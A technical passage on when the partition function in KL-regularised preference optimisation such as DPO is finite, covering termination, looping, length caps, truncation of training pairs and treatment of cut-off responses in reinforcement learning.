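Even a weak bound of this kind rules out some behaviour that termination alone permits. An appendix to *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes a model with a one-token vocabulary whose responses have length n with probability 1/log₂(n + 1) − 1/log₂(n + 2). These probabilities sum to one, so the model terminates, but about 5% of its responses have a million tokens or more. Its entropy, the average of −log π(y), is infinite. A model with a positive ε has finite entropy, because its average length is finite and each token adds at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

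### The optimal policy also terminates

If Z is finite, the optimal policy stops with probability one. One can show this by writing the policy as a model that generates one token at a time. For any prefix s, let W(s) be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y that begin with s, so that W(s) = Z when s is empty. After s, the optimal policy writes the token v with probability W(sv)/W(s), where sv is s followed by v. It stops with the remaining probability, π_ref(s) exp(r(s)/β)/W(s). Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, note that every distribution over finite strings has such a token-by-token form.

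Multiplying these probabilities along a prefix s gives W(s)/Z. Adding over all prefixes of length n gives the probability that the optimal policy writes at least n tokens:

P*(|y| ≥ n) = (1/Z) Σ_{|y| ≥ n} π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The sum on the right is the part of Z that comes from responses of length at least n. Since Z is finite, this part tends to zero as n grows, so the probability of endless output is zero.

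This calculation counts only finite responses, so it works even if the reference model sometimes runs for ever. Whether the reference model always stops matters if policies may also produce endless output. If every output in the two-token model has reward zero, including endless ones, the optimal policy is the reference model itself, which runs for ever two thirds of the time. If only finite responses count, Z = 1/3 and the optimal policy writes only a's, stopping with probability 0.3 after each one.

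With a terminating reference model, both versions of the problem have the same optimal policy. The formula for π* multiplies reference probabilities by exp(r/β)/Z, so endless output, which has probability zero under the reference model, also has probability zero under π*. The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives endless output a positive probability.

The bound on length does not necessarily hold for the optimal policy. In the borderline example of the previous section, the reference model stops with probability 1/2 after every token, but the optimal policy π*(n) ≈ 0.608/n² has an infinite average length. A Transformer that satisfies the conditions of Theorem 5.9 has a finite average length, so it cannot represent this policy exactly.

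### Decoding rules that remove the stop token

The results so far apply to sampling from a model's full distribution. In practice, software often considers only the most probable tokens at each step. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, top-k sampling draws from the k most probable, and nucleus or top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of leading tokens whose total probability exceeds p. If the stop token is never among the tokens considered, the output never ends. In an example from Du and colleagues, greedy decoding of the two-token model writes a for ever, even in the version that can stop after b.

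Welleck and colleagues prove that a model that terminates when sampled from its full distribution may never stop under a decoding rule that always drops at least the least probable token. Their example is a recurrent network that ranks the stop token last at every step, so any such rule always drops it. They also tested trained models on Wikipedia text with a limit of 1,500 tokens. Greedy decoding failed to stop for 12.35% of prompts with a simple recurrent network and 1.53% with an LSTM, a more elaborate kind. Sampling from the full distribution always stopped. For GPT-2, an early Transformer with 117 million parameters, 37.91% of greedy outputs reached a limit of 500 tokens.

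One of their remedies is to keep the stop token on the shortlist at every step, which they prove restores termination if the model's final vectors are bounded. Another is to change the model so that its stopping probability rises with every token. This reduced GPT-2's failure rate to zero but made its predictions worse, raising its perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25 (lower is better).

For DPO, the reference model π_ref is the full softmax distribution, whichever decoding rule people later use to generate text. A truncated distribution would be a poor choice because it might not terminate, and it would give many responses zero probability, which violates an assumption of the derivation.

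### Loops in recent models

Recent models still sometimes fail to stop, often because they repeat themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave problems from a school mathematics competition to open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a related 32-billion-parameter model looped in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Pipis and colleagues attribute it mainly to errors in learning. If the next useful step is hard to learn, the model gives relatively more probability to an easy one, such as restating a fact. They add that each repetition makes another more likely. *Circular Reasoning*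 (2026) reports that models repeat an idea in different words before they repeat the text itself.

Random sampling does not remove the problem entirely. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) collected 45,000 answers to mathematics problems from three models, using top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Only 31 answers reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended in an exactly repeating pattern. Five other long answers repeated themselves and then stopped, so a loop can end before the token limit.

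The failure rate depends heavily on the prompt. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, with both top-p and top-k sampling. One of the smaller models looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans. On a separate set of prompts, the four models they tested looped in 46 of 384 responses.

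A response can also reach the limit without looping. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) ran several models on hard programming problems at a temperature of 0.2, with 500 attempts per model. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached 128,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5 did so three times, and Qwen3.8-27B did so 150 times. Most of the cut-off responses already contained a complete solution, which the model kept rechecking. But in eight attempts, Qwen3.8-27B became unstable and reached a 250,000-token limit without producing any code. In one, it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times.

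Of the 150 Qwen responses that reached 128,000 tokens, 124 also reached 250,000, which gives a rough estimate of a real stopping probability. If that probability was constant over this range, it was about 1.6 in a million per token. This is far higher than the worst-case ε, but at that rate half of the remaining responses would still be unfinished after another 440,000 tokens.

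## Testing whether the partition function is finite

All the terms of the partition function are positive, so adding them in a different order gives the same total. One can therefore group the responses by length. Let P_ref(n) be the probability that the reference model's response has length n. Then

Z = Σ_n P_ref(n) · E_ref[ exp(r/β) | length n ]

where the second factor is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses of length n. Each length has finitely many responses, so each term is finite. The sum is finite only if the first factor falls fast enough to outweigh any growth in the second.

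Cotterell and colleagues call a scoring function on strings "normalizable" if the corresponding sum is finite, and they warn that ensuring this "can be difficult and restrictive". For many combinations of reward and reference model, three steps settle the matter:

1. Look for an upper limit on the reward. If there is one, Z is finite.
2. Otherwise, find the factor a by which P_ref(n) shrinks with each extra token in the long run, and the factor g by which the average of exp(r/β) grows. Z is finite if ag is below 1 and infinite if ag is above 1.
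3. If ag equals 1, compare the terms with a series whose behaviour is known, such as 1/nᵖ, which has a finite sum only if p is greater than 1.

In the earlier example with one point per token, a = 1/2 and g = e, so ag = 1.36 and Z is infinite. Z depends on the reward only through r/β, so multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves Z unchanged. Yamashita and colleagues note that this also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

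The second factor is the average of exp(reward/β), which can be far larger than exp(average reward/β), so a plot of average reward against length cannot show that Z is finite. Suppose P_ref(n) shrinks by 1% per token and β = 0.1. At every length n, 99% of responses have reward zero and the other 1% have a reward of 0.002 per token. The average reward is then 0.00002 per token, and exp(average reward/β) grows by only 0.02% per token, too slowly to offset the decline in P_ref(n). But the rare responses contribute 0.01 × exp(0.02n) to the second factor. This grows by about 2% per token, faster than P_ref(n) shrinks, so Z is infinite.

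### Rewards with an upper limit

If no response has a reward above R, the second factor is at most exp(R/β) at every length. The probabilities P_ref(n) sum to at most 1, so

Z ≤ exp(R/β)

This holds however slowly the reference model stops.

A learned reward model is often a Transformer with a linear head, which turns the final vector h into a single number, r = w·h + b. This reward has an upper limit if the Transformer satisfies the assumptions of the termination theorem in the previous section. In proving that theorem, Du and colleagues show that one closed, bounded region contains the final vectors for inputs of every length. The linear head is continuous, so it has a maximum R on that region, and the reward cannot exceed R for any prompt and response. This limit is an inference from their work, which does not discuss rewards. Many Transformers allow a more direct argument because they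 rescale the final vector to length √d, where d is its number of coordinates, before applying learned scaling factors. With d = 4,096, scaling factors of 1, a vector w of length 1 and b = 0, the reward must lie between −64 and 64.

The resulting upper bound on Z can be too loose to be useful. With R = 10 and β = 0.1, it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Since the best possible objective is β log Z, this bound only implies that the objective cannot exceed 10, which we already know because no policy can have an average reward above 10. Jensen's inequality gives the lower bound Z ≥ exp(E_ref[r]/β), so if the reference model's average reward is zero, Z could be anywhere between 1 and 2.7 × 10⁴³. Its value may depend on extremely rare responses. If responses with a reward of 10 have a total reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, they alone add about 2,700 to Z.

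Recent theoretical work often assumes bounded rewards. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, consider finitely many actions with expected rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the reward and samples from the optimal policy for that estimate. They bound its regret, the total shortfall in the objective over all rounds, by an expression that contains exp(2/β), which is about 4.9 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1. This factor comes from comparing the probabilities that two such policies assign to the same action. The values of exp(r/β) can differ by a factor of exp(1/β), and so can the two partition functions.

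*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also assumes finitely many actions and mean rewards between 0 and 1. When the penalty is strong enough, its regret bound grows in proportion to both 1/β and the number of actions. If each complete response is an action and there is no length cap, there are infinitely many actions. Z is still finite, but the regret bound gives no guarantee.

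### A fixed reward per token

Suppose the reference model always writes at least one token and stops with probability ε after each token. Then P_ref(n) = ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, and the mean length is 1/ε. Let the reward be c per token. From one length to the next, the terms of Z change by the factor

q = (1 − ε) exp(c/β)

so they form a geometric series. If q is below 1, its sum is

Z = ε exp(c/β) / (1 − q)

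If q is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and Z is infinite. Z is therefore finite exactly when

c/β < −log(1 − ε)

For small ε, the right-hand side is close to ε, so the reward per token divided by β must be less than roughly the stopping probability.

The table uses ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, for which the threshold is c = 0.001005.

| Reward per token, c | Factor q | Z | Mean length of optimal policy |
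|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99000 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99496 | 1.995 | 198.5 |
| 0.0009 | 0.99895 | 9.61 | 953 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 201 | 19,867 |
| 0.002 | 1.01000 | infinite | no optimal policy |

When Z is finite, the optimal policy also stops after each token with constant probability 1 − q. At c = 0.0005, this probability is about 0.005, half that of the reference model. As c approaches the threshold, the mean length grows without limit. The rewards are small, since at c = 0.002 a response must be 500 tokens longer to gain one point.

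A real model's stopping probability varies from prefix to prefix. If it is always at least ε, and the reward is at most c per token, the same inequality shows that Z is finite when c is small enough. For a Transformer, the worst-case ε of about 10⁻¹⁸ from the previous section guarantees this only for c below about 10⁻¹⁹ at β = 0.1. The rough estimate for very long responses from Qwen3.8-27B, 1.6 stops per million tokens, suggests a threshold near 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. With c at that threshold, an extra 100,000 tokens would add only 0.016 points of reward. The threshold depends on how often the model stops once a response is already very long, which is hard to infer from its typical response length.

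A reward proportional to length describes some data reasonably well. In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi cites a 2023 finding that some models' rewards grow linearly with length, and writes the reward as the length times a score per token. But such findings cover only the lengths in the data. If the reward model is a Transformer with a linear head and satisfies the assumptions above, its reward cannot keep rising for ever.

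A reward that levels off can still produce very long responses. If c = 0.002, as in the last row of the table, but the reward stops rising when it reaches 10 points, at 5,000 tokens, Z becomes finite, at about 8 × 10²¹, and an optimal policy exists. The mean length of its responses is about 5,000 tokens, compared with 100 for the reference model.

### Stopping probabilities that fall towards zero

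The softplus network of the previous section stops at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so the probability that its response has length n is

P_ref(n) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

which falls roughly as 1/n². Under a reward of c per token, the second factor is exp(cn/β). An exponential eventually outgrows any power of n, so Z is infinite for every positive c and every β. Jensen's inequality gives the same result more quickly, because the network's average length is infinite and so is its expected reward. Such a reward is heavy-tailed, a property that a later section examines.

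A reward that grows with the logarithm of length can give a finite Z. Let the reward be a log(n + 1), where a is now a positive constant and the added 1 avoids the logarithm of zero. Since exp(r/β) = (n + 1)^(a/β), the partition function is

Z = Σ_n (n + 1)^(a/β − 1) / (n + 2)

For large n, the terms behave like n^(a/β − 2), so their sum is finite exactly when a/β is below 1. With β = 0.1, a = 0.05 gives Z = 1.86, while a = 0.1 gives an infinite Z, even though a response of a million tokens has a reward of only 1.4.

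This threshold is hard to detect from partial sums, as in the earlier example with terms 1/n. At a/β = 0.9, Z is about 9.66, but lengths below one million contribute only 7.14. At a/β = 1, where Z is infinite, the same lengths contribute 13.4.

A Transformer that meets the conditions of the termination theorem cannot have a tail that decays this slowly, so the example matters for other architectures, such as some recurrent networks.

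### Models with several states

A model that usually gives a short answer but sometimes starts to repeat itself has two stopping probabilities, one for each mode. Suppose it starts by answering. After each token of the answer, it stops with probability 0.05, starts repeating with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues. After each repeated token, it stops with probability 0.001 and otherwise repeats again.

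The mean number of answering tokens is 1/0.06, or 16.7. One response in six enters the repeating mode, which lasts 1,000 tokens on average. The overall mean length is therefore 16.7 + 1,000/6, or about 183 tokens.

Let the reward be c = 0.0002 per token and β = 0.1, so each token multiplies exp(r/β) by exp(0.002) = 1.002. A single-state model with the same mean length as the two-state model stops with probability 1/183.3, or 0.00545, after each token. Its Z is finite when c/β is below 0.00547. Here c/β is 0.002, and Z is 1.58. In the two-state model, the weight of unfinished repeating responses is multiplied by 0.999 × 1.002 = 1.001 with each token. This is above 1, so Z is infinite.

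The table gives the part of Z that comes from responses of at most N tokens.

| Longest response, N | One state | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.58 | about 3,700 |
| 100,000 | 1.58 | about 4 × 10⁴² |

At 1,000 tokens, the two-state model has the smaller partial sum, even though its full sum is infinite. Lowering the probability of starting to repeat delays the visible growth, but Z is still infinite. If that probability were one in a trillion per token, the growth would not show until responses were tens of thousands of tokens long.

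For more states, matrices do the bookkeeping. Let entry (i, j) of the matrix M be the probability of moving from state i to state j, multiplied by exp(reward/β) for the token written in state i. In the example,

M = 1.002 × [0.94, 0.01; 0, 0.999]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. Multiplying by M once adds one more token to every unfinished response, so the entries of Mᵏ collect the weights of all routes that write k tokens. *Higher-order Derivatives of Weighted Finite-state Machines* (2021) gives the general form. The total weight of all paths of length k is a start vector times the k-th power of the matrix times a vector of end weights, and the weights define a distribution only if their sum over k is positive and finite.

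The long-run growth rate of these powers is the spectral radius ρ(M), the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of M. If every state lies on some route from the start to a stop, Z is finite exactly when ρ(M) is below 1. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.942 and 1.001, so ρ(M) = 1.001 and Z is infinite. ρ(M) reaches 1 at a reward of about 0.0001 per token. At half that reward, ρ(M) is 0.9995 and Z is 1.18.

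The condition on states matters because a model can have a state from which it never stops. No finite response passes through such a state, so it adds nothing to Z, but it can still raise the spectral radius. Du and colleagues therefore trim useless states before calculating a model's probability of stopping. Their two-token model writes b for ever after the first b. With zero reward, its full matrix has spectral radius 1. Removing the b state leaves a single entry, 0.7, which is the probability of writing another a, and Z is 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. With a reward of c per token, Z is finite as long as 0.7 exp(c/β) < 1, or c/β < 0.357.

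Different kinds of token can also earn different rewards. If answering tokens in the repeating example still earn 0.0002 each but repeated tokens earn nothing, the second eigenvalue falls to 0.999 and Z is 1.03. Not rewarding repetition is therefore enough to keep Z finite in this example, without penalising every long response.

If ρ(M) is below 1, the sum over all lengths has a closed form that uses the inverse of I − M, where I is the identity matrix. *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost* (2025) relies on the same condition and shows how to rescale such a machine so that the weights leaving each state sum to at most 1, without changing the weight of any string. This rescaling resembles rewriting the optimal policy as a model that generates one token at a time.

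The closed form can give a believable answer even when Z is infinite. For the two-state model with a reward of 0.0002 per token, inverting I − M gives 0.69, which is positive and of a reasonable size but meaningless because the series diverges. One should therefore check the spectral radius before inverting the matrix.

When ρ(M) is 1 or more, *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata* (2026) makes the total finite by dividing each string's weight by ζ raised to the power of the string's length, where ζ is slightly larger than ρ(M). This is equivalent to subtracting β log ζ from the reward for each token. For the repeating model, a deduction of just over 0.0001 per token is enough. The deduction changes the preferences between responses of different lengths, which subtracting a constant from every reward would not do.

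A large language model has too many states for the spectral test to be practical. Even if the model saw only the last k tokens, each possible sequence of k tokens would be a state, and the matrix would be far too large to store. The test is more useful for simplified models in which a few states stand for kinds of behaviour, such as answering, rechecking and looping. The result then depends on how well those states describe the language model's long responses.

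### The token-level value function

The same calculation appears in the token-by-token account of DPO. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues define the optimal value V*(s) of a prefix s as the best objective obtainable from that point on. This value equals β log Z(s), where Z(s) is the partition function for everything that can follow s, counting only rewards still to come. At the start of the response, Z(s) is the partition function Z.

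Their recursion for V* becomes simpler when written in terms of Z(s):

Z(s) = π_ref(EOS|s) exp(r(s,EOS)/β) + Σ_v π_ref(v|s) exp(r(s,v)/β) Z(sv)

where r(s,v) is the reward for writing the token v after s. The first term covers stopping immediately, and the others cover each possible next token. Rafailov and colleagues set the value of a finished response to zero and work backwards. Without a length limit, one can start by giving unfinished responses zero weight and apply the recursion repeatedly. After k rounds, the result includes every response that the model can finish within k steps. The results therefore rise towards Z, like the partial sums in the grouping by length.

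In the one-state model, the situation before each new token is always the same, so the recursion reduces to one equation:

Z = exp(c/β) (ε + (1 − ε) Z)

With ε = 0.01, β = 0.1 and c = 0.0005, the equation's solution is 1.995, as in the table. With c = 0.002, the only solution is −1.02. This cannot be a partition function, because a partition function is a sum of positive terms. β log Z would also have no real value, so no finite V* exists for this reward.

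Even when Z is finite, the recursion can have other solutions. If the solution may depend on t, the number of tokens already written, then 1.995 + A/qᵗ also satisfies the recursion at c = 0.0005 for any positive A. The corresponding policy has a stopping probability that shrinks geometrically with t, so by the termination criterion it sometimes runs forever. Setting the value to zero at the end of every response does not exclude these solutions, because that condition never applies to a response that doesn't end.

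These examples show why Lemma 1 of *From r to Q* needs an assumption about response length. The lemma states that, under mild assumptions, rewards correspond one to one with optimal Q-functions, which give the best future objective after each possible next token. The proof works "backwards from a leaf node", the end of a response. This is sound if there is a longest response, but without one a reward may have no finite Q-function, or the recursion may leave several candidates. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work on such correspondences used a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and that training from human feedback typically does not.

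Because the true partition function is the smallest positive solution of the recursion, one can prove that Z is finite without calculating it. Suppose that substituting a positive function H(s) into the recursion makes the left-hand side at least as large as the right-hand side at every prefix s. The repeated calculation starts below H and never rises above it, so Z is at most the value of H at the start. This method works for models with infinitely many states if one can find a suitable H.

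### Why no test works for every reward

Lin and McCarthy (2022), in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, prove that no algorithm can calculate Z for every reward that a computer can evaluate. In their construction, adapted to the present terms, the reference model writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3 at every step. The reward depends on a chosen computer program that takes no input. A string that records a complete run of the program until it halts has reward β log(1 + k·3ⁿ⁺¹), where n is the string's length and k is some positive number. Every other string has reward zero.

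The program has at most one such record, and its reward raises Z by k compared with a reward of zero. Z is therefore 1 + k if the program halts and 1 if it runs for ever. Checking whether a given string is a valid record is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Lin and McCarthy also show that no randomised algorithm can estimate Z to within a fixed factor with probability above two thirds for every case. Partial sums over longer and longer strings converge to Z, but no general method can determine how close they are.

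A small change to the construction shows that no algorithm can always tell whether Z is finite. Every string of length n now has reward (n + 1)β log 3 if the program halts within n steps, and zero otherwise. If the program never halts, Z = 1. If it halts, every sufficiently long string contributes exactly 1, so Z is infinite. An algorithm that could always tell whether Z is finite would therefore solve the halting problem.

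Lin and McCarthy show that Transformers can carry out constructions of this kind, but their Transformers calculate with unlimited precision and use position encodings that include n and 2ⁿ. These encodings grow without limit, so the bound on Transformer rewards does not apply to these Transformers.

If the reward is at most R and the probability of stopping at each token is at least ε, the sum over responses of up to N tokens falls short of Z by at most exp(R/β)(1 − ε)ᴺ. With R = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this bound drops below 0.01 at about 10,400 tokens. However, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the sum up to that length has about 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰ terms.

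## Capping response length

A length cap L leaves only 1 + V + V² + … + Vᴸ possible responses, where V is the number of tokens besides the stop token. The partition function is then a finite sum, so it exists as long as rewards are finite, and the formula for the optimal policy needs no further assumption (see the section on its derivation). Lin and McCarthy's halting-problem argument no longer applies, because a program could in principle compute the sum.

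The optimal policy can still depend on the cap L. It gives a response y the probability π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z_L, where Z_L is the capped partition function. If the uncapped sum is finite, Z_L approaches a limit as L grows, and so does this probability. If the uncapped sum is infinite, Z_L grows without bound while the numerator stays fixed, so the probability of y tends to zero. The total probability of any finite set of responses, such as all those shorter than 1,000 tokens, also tends to zero. In this case, the optimal policy keeps shifting to longer responses as L grows.

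### Two conventions for unfinished responses

A cap also needs a rule for output that has not reached the stop token after L tokens. The finish-only convention excludes such output by conditioning the reference model on finishing within L tokens, which divides the reference probability of each remaining response by P_ref(|y| ≤ L). One can sample from this distribution by discarding unfinished outputs and trying again.

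The cut-and-score convention keeps the first L tokens and gives them a reward, as it would any other response. The probability of an unfinished string is the product of its L token probabilities, with no factor for the stop token. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this convention in its formal model of training from human feedback, where a text ends at the stop token or above a certain length. The convention makes a separate check for termination unnecessary, since every output ends by step L.

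The one-state model from the previous section stops with probability 0.01 after each token. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 0.002 per token, its uncapped partition function is infinite, because each term in the sum is about 1.01 times the one before. A cap of L = 1,000 tokens hardly affects the reference model, which exceeds that length about once in 23,000 responses.

Under the finish-only convention, the optimal policy gives length n a probability proportional to 1.01ⁿ, up to n = 1,000. Its mean length is 900 tokens, and 63% of its responses are 901 to 1,000 tokens long. Under the cut-and-score convention, finished responses contribute about 21,400 to Z_L and unfinished ones about 20,900, so about half of all responses hit the cap. The mean length is 950 tokens.

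The table compares this reward with a smaller one, 0.0005 per token, for which the uncapped partition function is finite.

| Reward per token | Cap L | Mean length, finish-only | Mean length, cut-and-score | Share cut off, cut-and-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 900 | 950 | 49.5% |
| 0.002 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 3,949 | 49.5% |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 192 | 195 | 0.3% |
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 198.5 | 198.5 | below 0.0000001% |

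With the larger reward, raising the cap by 3,000 tokens makes the average response 3,000 tokens longer. The choice of convention also always matters, because half the responses hit the cap however high it is. With the smaller reward, the cap and the convention make little difference when the cap is 1,000 tokens and almost none when it is 4,000.

The larger reward also requires the policy's behaviour to depend on how many tokens it has generated. Under the finish-only convention with L = 1,000, the optimal policy's probability of stopping is about 1.3 in a million at token 100, 0.6% at token 900 and 100% at token 1,000. The reference model's is 1% throughout.

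### Comparing results at different caps

A cap is harmless only if the results barely change as the cap L grows. Comparing several caps can check this, but only over the range of lengths tried. For example, the two-state model from the previous section has a reward of 0.0002 per token. If its probability of starting to repeat is one in a trillion per token, the optimal policy's mean length under the finish-only convention is 21 tokens at both L = 1,000 and L = 10,000, but about 99,000 at L = 100,000.

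Most of the available comparisons on real models change the response length limit after training. In the programming tests by Gao and colleagues, increasing Qwen3.8-27B's limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens raised its score from 66.8% to 70.0%. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned on answers without written reasoning reached the 32,768-token limit on 39.8% of chemistry questions. A larger limit might have let some of these responses finish.

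Such tests measure how much of a trained model's output lies beyond the limit L, but they do not show how the optimal policy depends on L. That would require training the model again with a different limit.

### Context windows and generation limits

In practice, developers set several limits on length, usually for reasons of memory and cost. One is the context window, the longest sequence a model can handle, counting prompt and response together. Hugging Face, which maintains the training library TRL, gives the example of Qwen3-4B, which was trained on sequences of up to 40,960 tokens. The model wasn't trained on positions beyond that, but software can extend the window by rescaling position information.

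The prompt takes up part of the window, so the cap on the response is the window size minus the length of the prompt. In the example with 0.002 points per token, lengthening the prompt by 500 tokens would shorten the optimal response by about 500 tokens, even if the question stayed the same.

A generation limit ends a response after a set number of tokens, and this limit need not match the lengths used in training. For DPO on its cloud service, AWS requires one setting for the longest training sequence, between 256 and 131,072 tokens, and another for the longest generated response, between 100 and 200,000 tokens. A developer can therefore allow responses longer than any the model saw during DPO.

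### Truncating long preference pairs

DPO trainers also limit the length of training examples. In Hugging Face's TRL library, the limit is set by max_length, which defaults to 1,024 tokens (*DPO Trainer*). The trainer cuts longer sequences at the end. An option to cut from the start instead is deprecated, and setting max_length to None turns truncation off.

The limit applies to the prompt and response together. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* explains that TRL no longer has separate limits for the two, and advises users to filter or shorten long examples beforehand. With the default limit of 1,024 tokens, a 900-token prompt leaves room for 124 response tokens. If the prompt fills the limit, no response tokens remain to score. Both log-ratios are then zero, so the pair has a loss of log 2 and does not change the model.

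Cutting the end of a response usually removes its stop token as well. The trainer in EasyDeL, another library, appends a stop token to the end of every response. If the trainer keeps the first 1,000 tokens of a 1,500-token response, their log-probabilities sum to the log-probability that a response begins with those tokens. This sum leaves out the other 500 tokens and the probability of stopping after them. If training raised that stopping probability from 0.2 to 0.8, it would add log 4 = 1.386 to the full log-ratio, or 0.139 to the implicit reward at β = 0.1, but would add nothing to the truncated log-ratio.

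If the preferred response exceeds the length limit and the rejected one does not, the loss includes only the rejected response's stop token. Training can then lower the loss by making the model less likely to stop after the rejected response, while the loss does not reward stopping after the preferred one. Many such pairs could push the model towards longer responses.

Truncation also changes what the implicit reward measures. For a cut response s, let A(s) be the reference model's average of exp(r/β) over all complete responses that begin with s. If Z is finite, the probability that a response begins with s is A(s)/Z times as high under the optimal policy as under the reference model. The implicit reward of s is therefore β log A(s), up to a constant that cancels within the pair. This reward depends on all the ways s could continue, whereas the judge compared two specific complete responses.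 The truncated loss would be exactly right under the cut-and-score convention if the judge had read only the cut versions.

The loss in quality can still be small. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO after cutting every response to a fixed share of its tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model, correcting for length.

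| Share of each response kept | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.45 |
| 100% | 24.90 |
| 50% | 25.19 |
| 40% | 24.85 |
| 33% | 23.51 |
| 25% | 21.13 |

Training on the first half of each response worked as well as training on the full responses, while training on the first quarter gave no improvement over the original model. Qi and colleagues also found that a DPO-trained model differs from its reference model mostly in the early tokens. They warn that training only on the beginnings of responses may improve scores without bringing the model closer to what people value. Their cuts removed the stop token from both responses in a pair, so the experiment does not test pairs in which only one response loses it.

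Libraries handle long pairs differently. In March 2026, albertvillanova proposed that TRL always cut from the end (*Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, 2026). Another maintainer noted in the discussion that Torchtune cuts from the end by default, OpenRLHF cuts and then replaces the last remaining token with a stop token, and Axolotl drops pairs that are too long. The maintainer thought dropping them made more sense, and the two agreed that TRL should eventually offer this option.

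Each method has a drawback. Forcing a stop token into a preferred response can teach the model to stop in the middle of a sentence. Dropping long pairs, as Liu and colleagues did above 64K tokens for LLM-jp-4, keeps every remaining log-probability correct but removes the data about long responses. Keeping the end of a sequence can fail. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, TRL user jdebaer reported that version 0.16.0 could discard all of a short answer and keep only the padding after it. The software then averaged over zero tokens.

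### Cut-off responses in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training, so developers must choose a generation limit and decide how to reward a response that reaches it. The usual practice is to give every cut-off response a low reward, which can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes two alternatives.

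Overlong filtering leaves cut-off responses out of the loss. Soft overlong punishment subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with response length. In DAPO's experiments, a correct answer earned 1 point and an incorrect one −1. The penalty was zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rose steadily to one point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stopped.

The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and added their techniques one at a time to GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

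| Technique added | Score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | 36 |
| A higher limit on probability increases | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 |
| Skipping questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The two changes to cut-off responses account for 9 of the 20 points gained. Since each row builds on the ones above, a different order might have divided the gains differently.

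Later results vary with the setting. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither technique helped a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. Filtering produced the longest responses and soft punishment the shortest. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests that the benefit of filtering depends on the cap. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens in turn. At the start of the 8K stage, about 30% of responses were too long, and filtering clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16K and almost vanished at 24K. At 32K, filtering lowered the model's score on AIME 2024 from 71.4% to 70.2%. The model trained without filtering still scored higher when both versions could write 64K tokens, with 73.0% against 72.4%.

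Filtering removes the direct penalty for not finishing. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) describes filtering as setting a response's advantage to zero, so GRPO treats the response as if it had earned the average reward. In that paper's experiments on coding models, filtering more of the cut-off responses made output lengths grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Filtering only some of them, excluding wrong and repetitive answers, made training more stable than filtering all or none.

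Models trained under a cap often learn to stay below it. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses exceeded a 3,072-token limit at the start of training, and fewer did later. During AceReason-Nemotron's 8K stage, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, a drop its developers attribute to the limit. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut the share of responses reaching a 32K limit from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the mean length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700.

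This is the opposite of the crowding near the cap in the worked example. These systems mainly reward correct answers, so extra length earns no reward in itself, and a response cut off before its answer usually gets no credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that uses this deliberately by giving cut-off responses zero reward and lowering the length limit from round to round.

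Soft punishment remains in use. In *ReSPO* (2026), the penalty starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches one point at 8,192, so at the limit a correct answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns −2. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends the same penalty from one fixed cap to many budgets. It halves the penalty because its task reward runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1.

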